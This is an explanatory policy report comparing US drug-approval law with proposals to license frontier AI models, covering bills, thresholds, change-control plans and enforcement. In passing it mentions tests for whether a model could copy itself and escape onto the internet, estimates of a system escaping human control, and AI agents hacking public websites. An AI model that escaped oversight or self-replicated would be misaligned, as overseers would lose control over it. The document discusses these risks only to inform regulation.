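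A bad rating did not take a drug off the market. Courts blocked the FDA's first attempts to remove some of these drugs, including Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn, and the agency faced a formal hearing on every drug it wanted to withdraw. It responded with rules, finalized in May 1970, that defined what counted as evidence. A company could compare its drug with a placebo, another treatment, no treatment or the records of earlier patients. Studies without any such control did not count. To get a hearing to defend an old drug, a company had to produce positive results from at least two acceptable studies.

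Junod writes that by the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and granted none. The lawyers Richard Merrill and Peter Barton Hutt attributed this partly to the agency's decision to start with the easiest targets and partly to the fact that few studies from before 1962 could meet the new rules. Much of that early research was poor by any standard, though companies could fairly complain that the FDA was judging it by a later one. Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of the old studies "inadequate beyond belief" and said that many had no written plan.

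The Supreme Court settled the dispute in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), a case about Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and threatened miscarriage. The Court upheld the rules on controlled studies and agreed that doctors' beliefs about a drug, however sincere, were not a reliable guide to whether it worked. It also allowed the FDA to deny a hearing when a company's papers plainly contained no evidence of the required kind, so the agency no longer had to hold a trial-like hearing for every drug supported only by testimonials. The Court found that Hynson had submitted enough evidence to deserve a hearing.

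By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 were still pending. Almost a third of the products it had decided on had failed, after years on sale. A product failed if its maker could not support its claims, so some of the failures may have done some good. Even so, the figures are the best evidence that Kefauver's witnesses were right about worthless drugs. They also show how slow it is to apply a new standard to products that people already use, since some cases were still open 22 years after the law passed.

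### One trial or two

The 1962 definition refers to "investigations" in the plural but gives no number. The FDA generally took it to mean at least two adequate and well-controlled trials. In 1997 Congress added that a single trial could be enough if the company also supplied "confirmatory evidence", and the FDA published guidance on this the following year. Sources of confirmatory evidence include animal models, similar drugs, research on how the drug acts in the body, and the records of patients in ordinary care.

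Single trials have since become common. According to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, a main trial intended to support approval. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that one was the most common number of supporting studies from 2017 on.

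The FDA described two trials as the normal requirement for most drugs until December 2025, when its commissioner, Marty Makary, told the news site STAT that one would soon be the default, as RAPS reported in *This Week at FDA*. Two months later, he and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines and other biological products, argued for the change in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) begins with the statistical reason for a second trial. By the usual convention, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in a trial, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that this happens in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

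They argue that this calculation matters less than it used to. It applies to inert substances, and companies now usually know a good deal about how a drug works before they test it on thousands of people. Their example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its effect later showed up in national death rates. They add that a second trial is no protection if both trials use a poor comparison or a dubious endpoint. They estimate that a pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million, and it may take years.

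Whether they are right depends largely on how many of the drugs that reach the final stage work. In an invented example, 1,000 drugs reach that stage, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. The example is only an illustration and leaves out confirmatory evidence.

| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
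| 300 of 1,000 | One | 270 | About 18 |
| 300 of 1,000 | Two | 243 | Fewer than 1 |
| 50 of 1,000 | One | 45 | About 24 |
| 50 of 1,000 | Two | About 41 | Fewer than 1 |

If 300 of the drugs work, about 6% of those approved after a single trial are useless. A second trial would remove nearly all of these but would also reject 27 good drugs. If only 50 work, about a third of the drugs approved after one trial are useless. Prasad and Makary's argument is therefore strongest for drugs like imatinib, where good biological evidence makes success likely in advance. They accept a similar point, since they say the FDA may still require a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measures a surrogate endpoint.

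One trial could also give the same protection against a chance finding as two if the FDA demanded a much stronger result from it. The European Medicines Agency has taken roughly this approach since 2001. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, the agency accepts a single study only if it is "exceptionally compelling" and its statistical result is considerably stronger than the usual threshold. A second trial would still help catch errors specific to the first, such as those caused by a badly run hospital site or an unusual group of patients.

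Former FDA leaders also criticised how the agency had developed and announced the change, as Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). BioSpace's *It's Official* reported that the policy had pushed out at least one high-ranking official. Makary left the agency in May 2026. In July his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, wrote an unpublished letter to a member of Congress promising to return to conventional ways of announcing policy, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026).

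The one-trial policy outlasted Makary because the FDA had by then put it into draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The 2019 version began with two trials as the way to meet the standard, while the June 2026 version begins with one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Under the new version, a company can combine either an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial with confirmatory evidence from early-phase research, as the Center for Science in the Public Interest explains in its comments on the *FDA draft guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

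The 2026 draft is stricter than the 2019 version in one respect. The 2019 version allowed a single large trial at many hospitals to substitute for two trials. The FDA removed this passage because, according to its notice announcing the new draft, a company that relies on one trial must always supply confirmatory evidence too. The FDA also argues in the notice that accepting somewhat more uncertainty is justified in certain critical settings, because it must weigh that uncertainty against the risk of rejecting or delaying a treatment that works.

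The draft does not bind the FDA or companies, and it had not been finalized by early December 2026. The public comment period closed on 22 September. That month, the leaders of the European agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

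## The proposals to license AI models

Many proposals for regulating AI invoke the FDA, but only some would require an official to approve a model before its release. Others would let the government block a release without requiring approval for every model. One bill before the Senate would require testing but give no one the power to block a model that did badly.

### Tutt's agency for algorithms

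The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for the comparison in *An FDA for Algorithms*, which he circulated in 2016 and the *Administrative Law Review* published in 2017. His examples were self-driving cars, stock-trading programs and software that screens job applicants.

Tutt thought learning algorithms resembled drugs because even their makers cannot reliably predict or explain what they do. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it found that the drug worked far better against erectile dysfunction. Similarly, a programmer can describe how an algorithm learns without being able to foresee its mistakes. When an algorithm causes harm, the victim may be unable to show why. If a hiring program turns down too many women, the fault could lie in the code, the data or chance. Tutt therefore expected lawsuits to correct such products too slowly.

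"An FDA for Algorithms", by Andrew Tutt, proposes an agency that would sort algorithms into five types. Type 0 is a fixed set of instructions, Type 2 is a "black box" that nobody can easily explain, and Type 4 can improve itself. Most algorithms would face no federal scrutiny. For the rest, the agency could set standards, require disclosure or require approval before deployment, which the paper describes as "among the most aggressive positions" the agency could take.

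Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car would require 95% statistical confidence that the car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers in 2012. The company and the agency would agree on studies to prove this. The agency could also approve a program for motorways only and penalise anyone who used it elsewhere, which resembles the 1962 law's focus on the uses named on a drug's label. By the usual statistics for rare events, a company would need about 265 million miles of driving without a fatal accident to meet even this simple standard.

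Tutt answered the objection that regulation was premature by arguing that algorithms were improving so quickly that "too soon" could become "too late" almost at once. He used the history of the elixir and thalidomide to argue for creating the agency before a disaster. That history does show the harm caused by waiting, but in both cases Congress acted only after people had been harmed.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

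The idea reached Congress on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the subcommittee he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed that a model should have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts, not only the company or the agency, would check the results.

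Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, asked for an FDA-like review before large-scale deployment. He wanted an agency that would weigh a model's benefits against its risks and could recall the model later. His proposal was closer to drug law on this point than Altman's, which tested only for danger, because the FDA will accept serious side effects in a drug that does enough good.

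Altman's proposal combined licensing of models with licensing of companies. The tests applied to each model, but the licence covered the company's "effort". Kefauver had wanted a similar licence for drug manufacturers, but the Senate dropped it. A regulator can revoke a company licence if the developer hides evidence or neglects security, even when its latest model has passed every test.

Opponents responded quickly. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two advocates of light regulation, called licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Altman later changed his position and told another Senate hearing in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI.

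In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an independent body that would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report harmful incidents. The body could also audit the company. The framework did not set a standard for the tests or a deadline for licensing decisions.

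### Licences for release and for training

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) went into more detail about when a licence would be justified. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They worried about general-purpose models that could, for instance, help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Such abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and developers find it hard to prevent misuse once many people have access to a model.

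They proposed that a developer should need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and compared this to the testing of drugs before sale. The developer would get the licence, and keep it, by showing that it met a set of safety standards. It would have to test the model for dangerous abilities, assess how reliably people could control it, and let outside experts examine it. The results would then decide how the developer could release the model:

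- If severe harm is extremely unlikely, the developer can release it without further restrictions under these rules.
- If the tests are inconclusive, the developer limits who can obtain the parameters and watches for new evidence, perhaps for twelve months.
- If only some uses are dangerous, the developer releases it with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers.
- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it keeps the model back, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

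A licence required only for release might come too late. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company's own staff may use it heavily or have it invent things that the company then sells. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that governments might also license development. Before starting a large training run, a company might have to assess the risks, protect its models against theft and keep a register of safety incidents. They pointed out that American law already controls some dangerous research. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and laboratories must register to hold certain pathogens.

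The closest match in drug law is the investigational new drug application (IND), which is filed before a drug's first trial in people. It is a weaker control than a licence because the trial can go ahead unless the FDA objects.

The group supported licensing only where large-scale harm was a real possibility and less strict rules looked inadequate. It thought that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risks, and that governments should first invest in standards, tests and expert staff.

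*Certified Safe* (2024) laid out a full scheme for the largest AI projects. A developer would need explicit approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and would have to support its application with experiments on the model. The scheme is modeled mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's type certification, the agency's approval of an aircraft's design. Aviation officials follow a new aircraft through much of its development, so their procedure is a natural model for a regime that starts before training.

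### Gates for models and gates for uses

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, based its proposal on the regulation of medical devices. In 1976, Congress extended the requirement for premarket approval to devices in the FDA's highest risk category, Class III. Stein and Dunlop interviewed twenty experts and concluded that foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on, were at least as complex as these devices and possibly as dangerous.

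Under this proposal, a developer would notify the regulator of a large training run and document the data it used. Outside auditors would examine the model, and specialists would try to make it misbehave. The developer might also test it with a small number of users under the regulator's supervision, much as a drug company runs a clinical trial. The developer would then submit all the evidence and wait for approval before releasing the model widely.

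Anyone who wanted to use the model in a critical setting would need a second approval. For example, an energy regulator would review a model meant to help run a power grid, but this review would be easier because the model had already passed the general one. After release, companies would report harmful incidents and near misses, and the regulator could make them restrict or withdraw a model.

Stein and Dunlop acknowledged that good tests for many risks did not yet exist. They suggested that approval could depend at first on transparency and exploratory evidence, with stricter requirements to follow. Drug regulation went through a similar period, since the FDA took until 1970 to define the "well-controlled" studies that Congress had demanded in 1962. But in the meantime the FDA could refuse to approve a drug if its maker had no good evidence. An AI regulator that accepted thin evidence for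 several years would in effect be running a disclosure system, while its approval would give the public the impression that the models had been shown to be safe.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) favoured FDA-style checks on finished applications over checks on the underlying models. An evaluator can test whether a hospital's diagnostic tool works and whom it harms because the tool has a stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has none, and listing all the harms it might do could be impossible. AI Now thought that financial regulators' approach to risks across the whole banking system might be a better guide for these models, though it wanted developers at least to document their models. It called "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and took no position on whether the United States needed a new agency.

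Much of this disagreement comes from the different harms each group had in mind. A biased hiring tool does harm in a particular use, so it makes sense to check it there. A model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as the wrong person can query it, even if no hospital or employer has built a product on it, so licensing only applications would miss that danger.

### The bills in Congress

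Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model from consumers until the model met the bill's safety criteria. The bill's text is much weaker, because it contains no criteria for a model to meet.

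The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the code, training data and parameters. Officials would estimate how likely the system was to escape human control, help an enemy build weapons or cause other serious incidents, and would send the developer a report. Nobody could deploy a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

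The bill gives no one, including the Secretary of Energy, the power to refuse a release. As worded, it would let a developer that had cooperated put its model on sale the day after receiving a terrible report. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests. A developer could claim that it had "participated" once it had handed over the materials, the Department could reply that participation lasts until the tests are over, and a court might have to decide.

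The penalty has a similar weakness. A fine of a million dollars a day comes to $365 million a year. The bill allows higher fines but specifies no other sanction. AI Now had warned a year earlier that large technology companies often treat fines as a cost of doing business.

The bill makes more sense as preparation for a licensing law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would be based on the test results and include any certification or licensing rules those results supported. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Putting government testing before rules fits what Anderljung's group had recommended.

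Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A year later, the sponsors pressed the leaders of Congress for a vote. According to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they wrote that swarms of AI agents had recently hacked into public websites and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also just said publicly that they feared their own products threatened human existence.

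By then a different group of senators was negotiating a stronger law: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The law would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed how far the government's power should extend or who should test the models, and they had published no text by 14 September 2026.

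*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that the two parties still disagreed and that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. That same month, he blocked a separate bill that would have given an AI Safety Board 45 days' access to models before release.

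The proposals also faced obstacles outside the Senate. Solender reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, planned no action on AI before the election and warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax. But in October, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval.

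The warnings of September 2026 revived interest in existing bills, much as thalidomide had revived interest in Kefauver's drug bill. In 1962, unlike in 2026, the public had seen photographs of children the drug had injured, and the president asked for a tougher law.

### Which designs copy the 1962 law

The table compares the main proposals with the drug law. Most of the proposals don't cover what happens if the agency fails to answer, so the entries in that column are generally inferred from whether a release needs the agency's approval.

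| Design | What triggers review | What needs permission | Evidence due | Who decides | If the agency is silent | Duties after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 drug law | A new drug | Sale | Safety tests and controlled trials of effectiveness | The FDA | No sale | Report harms; the FDA can withdraw approval |
| Tutt | Opaque or dangerous algorithms in certain uses | Release | Studies against a performance standard | A new federal agency | No release | Keep to approved uses |
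| Altman, 2023 | Capabilities above a set scale | Large projects and release | Safety tests and independent audits | A new agency | No release | Keep to safety standards or lose the licence |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | The company's work on such models | Testing and risk management | An independent body | Not stated | Report incidents; accept audits |
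| Anderljung and colleagues | Models that could pose severe risks | Release, possibly also training | Risk assessments and outside scrutiny | Left open | No release | Monitor; repeat assessments |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Foundation models, perhaps only the most influential | Wide release, then high-risk uses | Audits, adversarial tests and small trials | An AI regulator, then sector regulators | No release | Report incidents; withdraw harmful models |
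| *Certified Safe* | The largest AI projects | Large training runs and release | Experiments showing safety | A regulator | No training or release | Continued monitoring |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ training calculations | Nothing, if the developer cooperates | Code, data and parameters on request | Nobody; the Energy Department only tests | Unclear, since the bill sets no deadline | No duty to report incidents |
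| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, 2026 | The most advanced models | Probably nothing, unless the government objects | Not settled | Not settled | Probably release | Not settled |

*Safe before sale* and *Certified Safe* follow the structure of the 1962 law most closely. In both, the developer must supply evidence and a regulator must approve the model, so a slow or understaffed agency would delay its release. Tutt's strictest option and the release licence proposed by Anderljung's group work the same way, although Tutt and Anderljung's group would use them more sparingly. Altman's plan has the same outline but far less detail.

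The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft looks more like the 1938 Act. The government could block a release, but it would have to notice the danger and act in time, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. If it did nothing, the product would go on sale. The final text could change this by requiring companies to wait for a decision. A fixed waiting period, like the 45 days in the AI Safety Board bill, gives officials time to examine a model, but this is of limited use unless they can also extend the wait or refuse the release.

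The Risk Evaluation Act is the one proposal that resembles drug approval only in name, and the press gave it that name. It would give officials more access to a developer's secrets than the 1938 Act gave the FDA to a drug maker's, but not the power to reject a product, which the FDA has had since 1938.

Most of these proposals also omit the best-known part of the 1962 law, the requirement to prove that a product works. Marcus did ask for benefits to be weighed, and AI Now argued that regulators should examine safety and efficacy together. Tutt wanted algorithms to be "safe and effective", but his sample standards mainly measure harm. Anderljung's group mentioned benefits only as something to consider when deciding on a release. The proposals generally combine the 1962 rule that a product can't be sold until the regulator approves it with the 1938 requirement that it be shown to be safe.

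### The case for a licence

A licence requirement gives companies a reason to study their products. AI Now cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who observed that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies do the research. The review of older drugs after 1962 supports her point, because many products failed once their makers had to show good evidence.

AI developers are in a somewhat different position because they already test their models extensively, and customers can often see for themselves whether a model writes working code. But developers have less reason to look hard for rare and severe dangers, because such tests cost money, a bad result could delay a launch, and most victims of a disaster would not be customers. Licensing would be most useful for getting developers to produce evidence about these dangers.

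A government could demand the same documents without having the power to refuse approval, and AI Now thinks that documentation alone would be a large improvement. But it also argues that regulators have the most influence just before a product enters the market, when the company wants their approval. Drug makers are slow to finish the post-approval studies they promise, which suggests that AI Now is right about this.

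A licence would also put the burden of proof on AI companies, which know far more about their models than officials do. Stein and Dunlop made this point in answer to critics who doubted that there were enough experts outside the companies to audit the models. The regulator would still need people who could recognise a bad study, but it would not have to conduct every study itself.

Putting the burden of proof on developers helps only to the extent that they can prove something useful. No company can show that its model lacks every dangerous ability, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. If the regulator instead accepted any well-written report, the burden would be a formality.

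Checking before release matters more when nobody can undo a mistake. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its parameters on several public websites, against Meta's terms. Punishing them in court would not have recovered the model. The argument is weaker for a model that customers reach only over the internet, since the developer can withdraw it unless someone has already stolen a copy.

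Supporters also expect a licence to increase public trust. Few hospitals or schools can test an AI model properly, just as few patients can test a pill, and a credible approval would let them rely on somebody else's tests. Licensing could also protect careful companies from being discredited by a reckless competitor. In a January 2022 poll, 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs, and 70% did in another survey in April 2023. The polls did not measure how long people would wait for a useful product or how much they would pay for the tests.

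Trust would also depend on how the agency used its power. In *Why an Independent Agency?*, AI Now warns that an FDA for AI could become "check-box certification" and distract from laws that officials can already enforce. Doctors take the FDA's approval seriously partly because the agency has kept drugs off the market when the evidence was poor. An AI regulator that approved every model would not help a hospital choose between them, and might lead the hospital to skip its own checks.

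## What would be licensed: general-purpose models, changes and copies

Drug licensing is manageable partly because it is clear what a licence covers. The FDA approves a company's application to sell a particular molecule for the uses on the label. A tablet in its tenth year on sale contains the same compound that was tested in the trials, so the trial results still apply. Officials can also pool reports from thousands of patients, because the patients all took the same drug.

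Carpenter and Ezell say approval regulation depends partly on these features, and note that the law itself created some of them. The company that files the application, called the sponsor, is responsible for the drug even if someone else discovered it. Patents and insurers also help, because a company must claim its molecule to patent it, and insurers generally pay only for drugs on their approved lists. A frontier model usually has a well-known developer, but it has no single intended use, it keeps changing after release, and other people can alter or copy it.

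### A product with no stated use

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson based much of their 2023 case against licensing on AI being a general-purpose technology. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, they note that the United States has never had a general regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics. It regulates particular applications, such as medical devices and vehicles. The risks of AI in policing have little in common with its risks in music, and dozens of agencies already have expertise in their own fields. Thierer and Chilson argue that a single agency for every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

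The AI Now Institute wants much stricter regulation than Thierer and Chilson do, but it also prefers that regulators check applications. It says that makers of general-purpose systems rarely make specific, testable claims. The 1962 law requires manufacturers to show that a drug does what its label says, and a trial could disprove almost nothing if a developer promises only a helpful assistant.

Doctors may lawfully prescribe an FDA-approved drug for uses the agency has not approved, a practice known as off-label prescribing. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and cancer doctors were soon prescribing it for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, years before the agency approved that use. Similarly, a regulator could approve an AI model on evidence about its main uses and let users decide whether to use it for others.

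But off-label prescribing is tolerable because doctors do it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that professional standards and the threat of lawsuits restrain doctors, while similar institutions for AI are at an early stage. AI Now notes that doctors must act in their patients' interest, whereas an employer that buys a hiring program owes no such duty to applicants. Even with doctors in charge, the FDA let thalidomide back only under unusual controls. Doctors and pharmacies had to register before supplying it, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests.

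A more convincing reply is that a licence for a model doesn't have to cover everything people do with it. Most proposals for frontier models concern a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, and officials can test for those without listing every other use. Thierer and Chilson's point about music and policing is a weak objection to a licence that narrow. A hospital also couldn't learn from the licence whether the model can read an X-ray. The Ada Lovelace Institute's second approval, for critical uses, would fill that gap, but it would be difficult to keep the two approvals consistent when the model changes.

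### Changes before and after approval

AI Now calls a drug a "fixed object" and AI systems "inherently variable". Thierer and Chilson wrote that developers ship updates weekly or even daily, and that many formal assessments would be out of date before anyone finished them. Many of those updates are presumably trivial, but a regulator would need some way to tell which ones are.

Customers can also change a model's risks by fine-tuning it or building scaffolding around it. With the right tools, a model that could only describe an attack on a computer network may be able to carry one out. The firms that deploy a model often choose its safeguards, including how closely to monitor users. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a regulator might therefore want to approve deployers' decisions too. But deployers generally have less expertise and money than the developer and often cannot see how the model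 was built, so the firms making some of the riskiest choices are poorly placed to test them.

Regulators could also have to decide whether a nearly identical model with a new name is a new product, for example when a developer trains a second model on the same data with the same design. The same question comes up after an accident, when officials need to know which other versions share the fault.

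Some risks of AI arise before there is a product to approve. Hardly anyone would want to steal a drug that failed in trials, but a model that its developer decides not to release is still useful to a thief and to the developer's own staff. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run, before certain later modifications, or even before a company operates a large data centre. The Senate draft that Stan described would let the government block a release, which is too late to address these earlier risks. Drug law does have an earlier check, since a company must make a filing before it first gives a compound to people. But those people can refuse to take part, whereas nobody outside an AI company can opt out of the risks of its training run.

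### One model under three rules

The choice of what triggers a licence is important. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, obtains a licence and sells access over the internet. It then does three things that are familiar in the industry. It trains the model further every month, using 3 × 10²⁴ calculations each time, lets customers fine-tune it, and stores the parameters on computers that someone might break into. One customer, a hospital software firm, uses 10²¹ calculations to fine-tune the model to recommend which emergency patients doctors should see first. Later a thief copies the parameters and posts them online.

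Suppose first that the law requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Whether the monthly update needs a new licence depends on which calculations the law counts. If only the new training counts, each update is far below the threshold, and the company could release updates for more than two and a half years before they together reached it. If the total counts, every update needs a licence, and so does the hospital version, although the hospital firm added only about one part in 300,000 of the computing.

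The Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 leaves a similar question open. According to the text on congress.wiki, "no person may deploy" an advanced system unless "that person" complies with duties that the bill places on developers. The hospital firm would deploy such a system, but it does not have the original training data to hand over.

A capability threshold would instead require a licence for any model that can do certain dangerous things, however much computing went into it. The monthly update would need a licence only if it added a dangerous ability or greatly strengthened one, but the company would have to test every update to find out. The hospital version probably would not need a licence, unless fine-tuning had made the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

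Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level across many tasks. A licensing law could use the same phrase for dangerous abilities, making the developer responsible from the start for changes that others are likely to make. Lawyers would then argue about whether "easily" covers only an afternoon of fine-tuning or also a month's work by twenty specialists.

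Under a rule based on use, the general model would need no licence, whether updated or not. The hospital product would need one, because a mistake could kill a patient. If that product ran on the latest version of the model, the developer's updates would change it every month after approval, without the hospital firm doing anything. The firm could stay on one version for as long as the developer offered it, or apply again after each update.

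| Event | Training-compute threshold | Capability threshold | Rule based on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's monthly update | New licence only if the law counts the total computing | New licence if tests show a new or much stronger dangerous ability | None for the developer; perhaps one for each licensed product built on the model |
| The hospital firm's version | New licence only if the law counts the total computing | Probably none, unless fine-tuning weakens the safeguards | Licence due |
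| The thief's copy | No new training, so a licence is due only if the law also covers distribution | Licence due, but nobody will apply | Licence due only from someone who puts the copy to a regulated use |

None of the three rules does much about someone who steals a model's parameters and posts them anonymously. In drug law, a firm that copies an approved tablet needs its own approval, and it usually applies because it wants to sell to pharmacies. The anonymous thief has no similar reason to apply.

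A compute threshold has the great advantage that a developer knows before training starts whether it will need a licence. Officials can also check the figure without testing the model. But the amount of computing is a rough guide to danger. AI Now objected in 2024 that a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations excluded every existing system, because it lay just above the largest model then in use. It also argued that risk depends heavily on where people use a model. Better training methods also make any fixed threshold less useful over time. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after.

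The Sanders-Casar bill, which would require a permit for work on "advanced" AI, deals with this by leaving the threshold to officials. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would define "advanced" and adjust the threshold over time. That would keep the rule current, but a company might start a training run in January without knowing whether it would need a permit by June.

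The thresholds probably work best together. Officials can use a computing threshold to choose which models to examine, then use capability tests to decide which of those need a licence. High-risk uses would still need their own rule, since even a small model can wrongly place a patient at the back of the queue.

### Approving changes in advance, or licensing the company

The FDA already regulates AI medical devices that change after approval. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology, though not all of the authorised devices have such plans.

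A plan for the invented model might let the developer release its monthly updates as long as each one passed an agreed set of safety tests. The developer would need to apply again before giving the model control of users' computers for the first time. Routine updates would not have to wait for an official's approval, which answers much of Thierer and Chilson's objection.

Device makers can usually predict what an update will do, which weakens the comparison with general-purpose models. A program that looks for tumours on scans has one job, and the manufacturer can measure whether a new version does it better. Rost notes that most of the authorised devices are narrow systems that FDA reviewers can still assess, and that none of them uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The developer of a frontier model, however, might train it to write better code and find that it has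 also become better at breaking into networks. A plan for such a model should therefore depend much more on what tests find after each change than on what the developer meant to change, although this would make the plan only as reliable as the tests.

Another way to avoid this problem is to license the developer, as Altman proposed in 2023 alongside tests for each model. The regulator would check how a company trains, tests and protects all its models, so it wouldn't have to decide whether each update counts as a new product. The licence could also cover training and internal use. As a side benefit, Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, regulated companies usually set up compliance departments, which keep records and explain the business to officials. OpenAI and Anthropic already had staff to document their assessments of catastrophic risk at the time.

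A careful company can still build a dangerous model, and a company licence doesn't show whether a particular model is safe. Officials might also hesitate to suspend a licence if that would cut off all the company's customers. If deployers needed licences too, the number of licence holders could become enormous. AI Now asks whether the "AI market" includes every firm that develops AI for its own use, which would make Walmart an AI company. Drug law combines the approaches, since the FDA approves each drug and also inspects the factory that makes it. A company licence with separate approval for major new models would be fairly similar.

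### Training that nobody reports

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator knows the model exists. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the two greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI are enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks to test for. A drug company can hardly hide a new medicine, because it needs hospitals and patients for its trials and later wants insurers to pay for the drug. Training a model is easier to hide because it takes place indoors and involves only staff and computers.

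Training a frontier model requires a large data centre, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators or the firms that rent out computing power could detect a training run from the spending on chips, processing time and electricity. The expense also keeps the number of frontier developers small, so regulators would have only a few companies to watch.

This kind of detection has limits. An electricity bill shows that a customer is using thousands of chips, but not whether the customer is training a new model or running an old one for millions of users. A developer that wanted to stay hidden could split the work among several providers, though training would be slower. As training methods improve, a dangerous model will also need less computing. Fine-tuning and scaffolding already need so little that nobody would notice them, so officials could watch for the original training run but not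 for most later changes.

The location of AI computing power helps American officials. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. But Chinese companies have built the strongest open-weight models with that small share.

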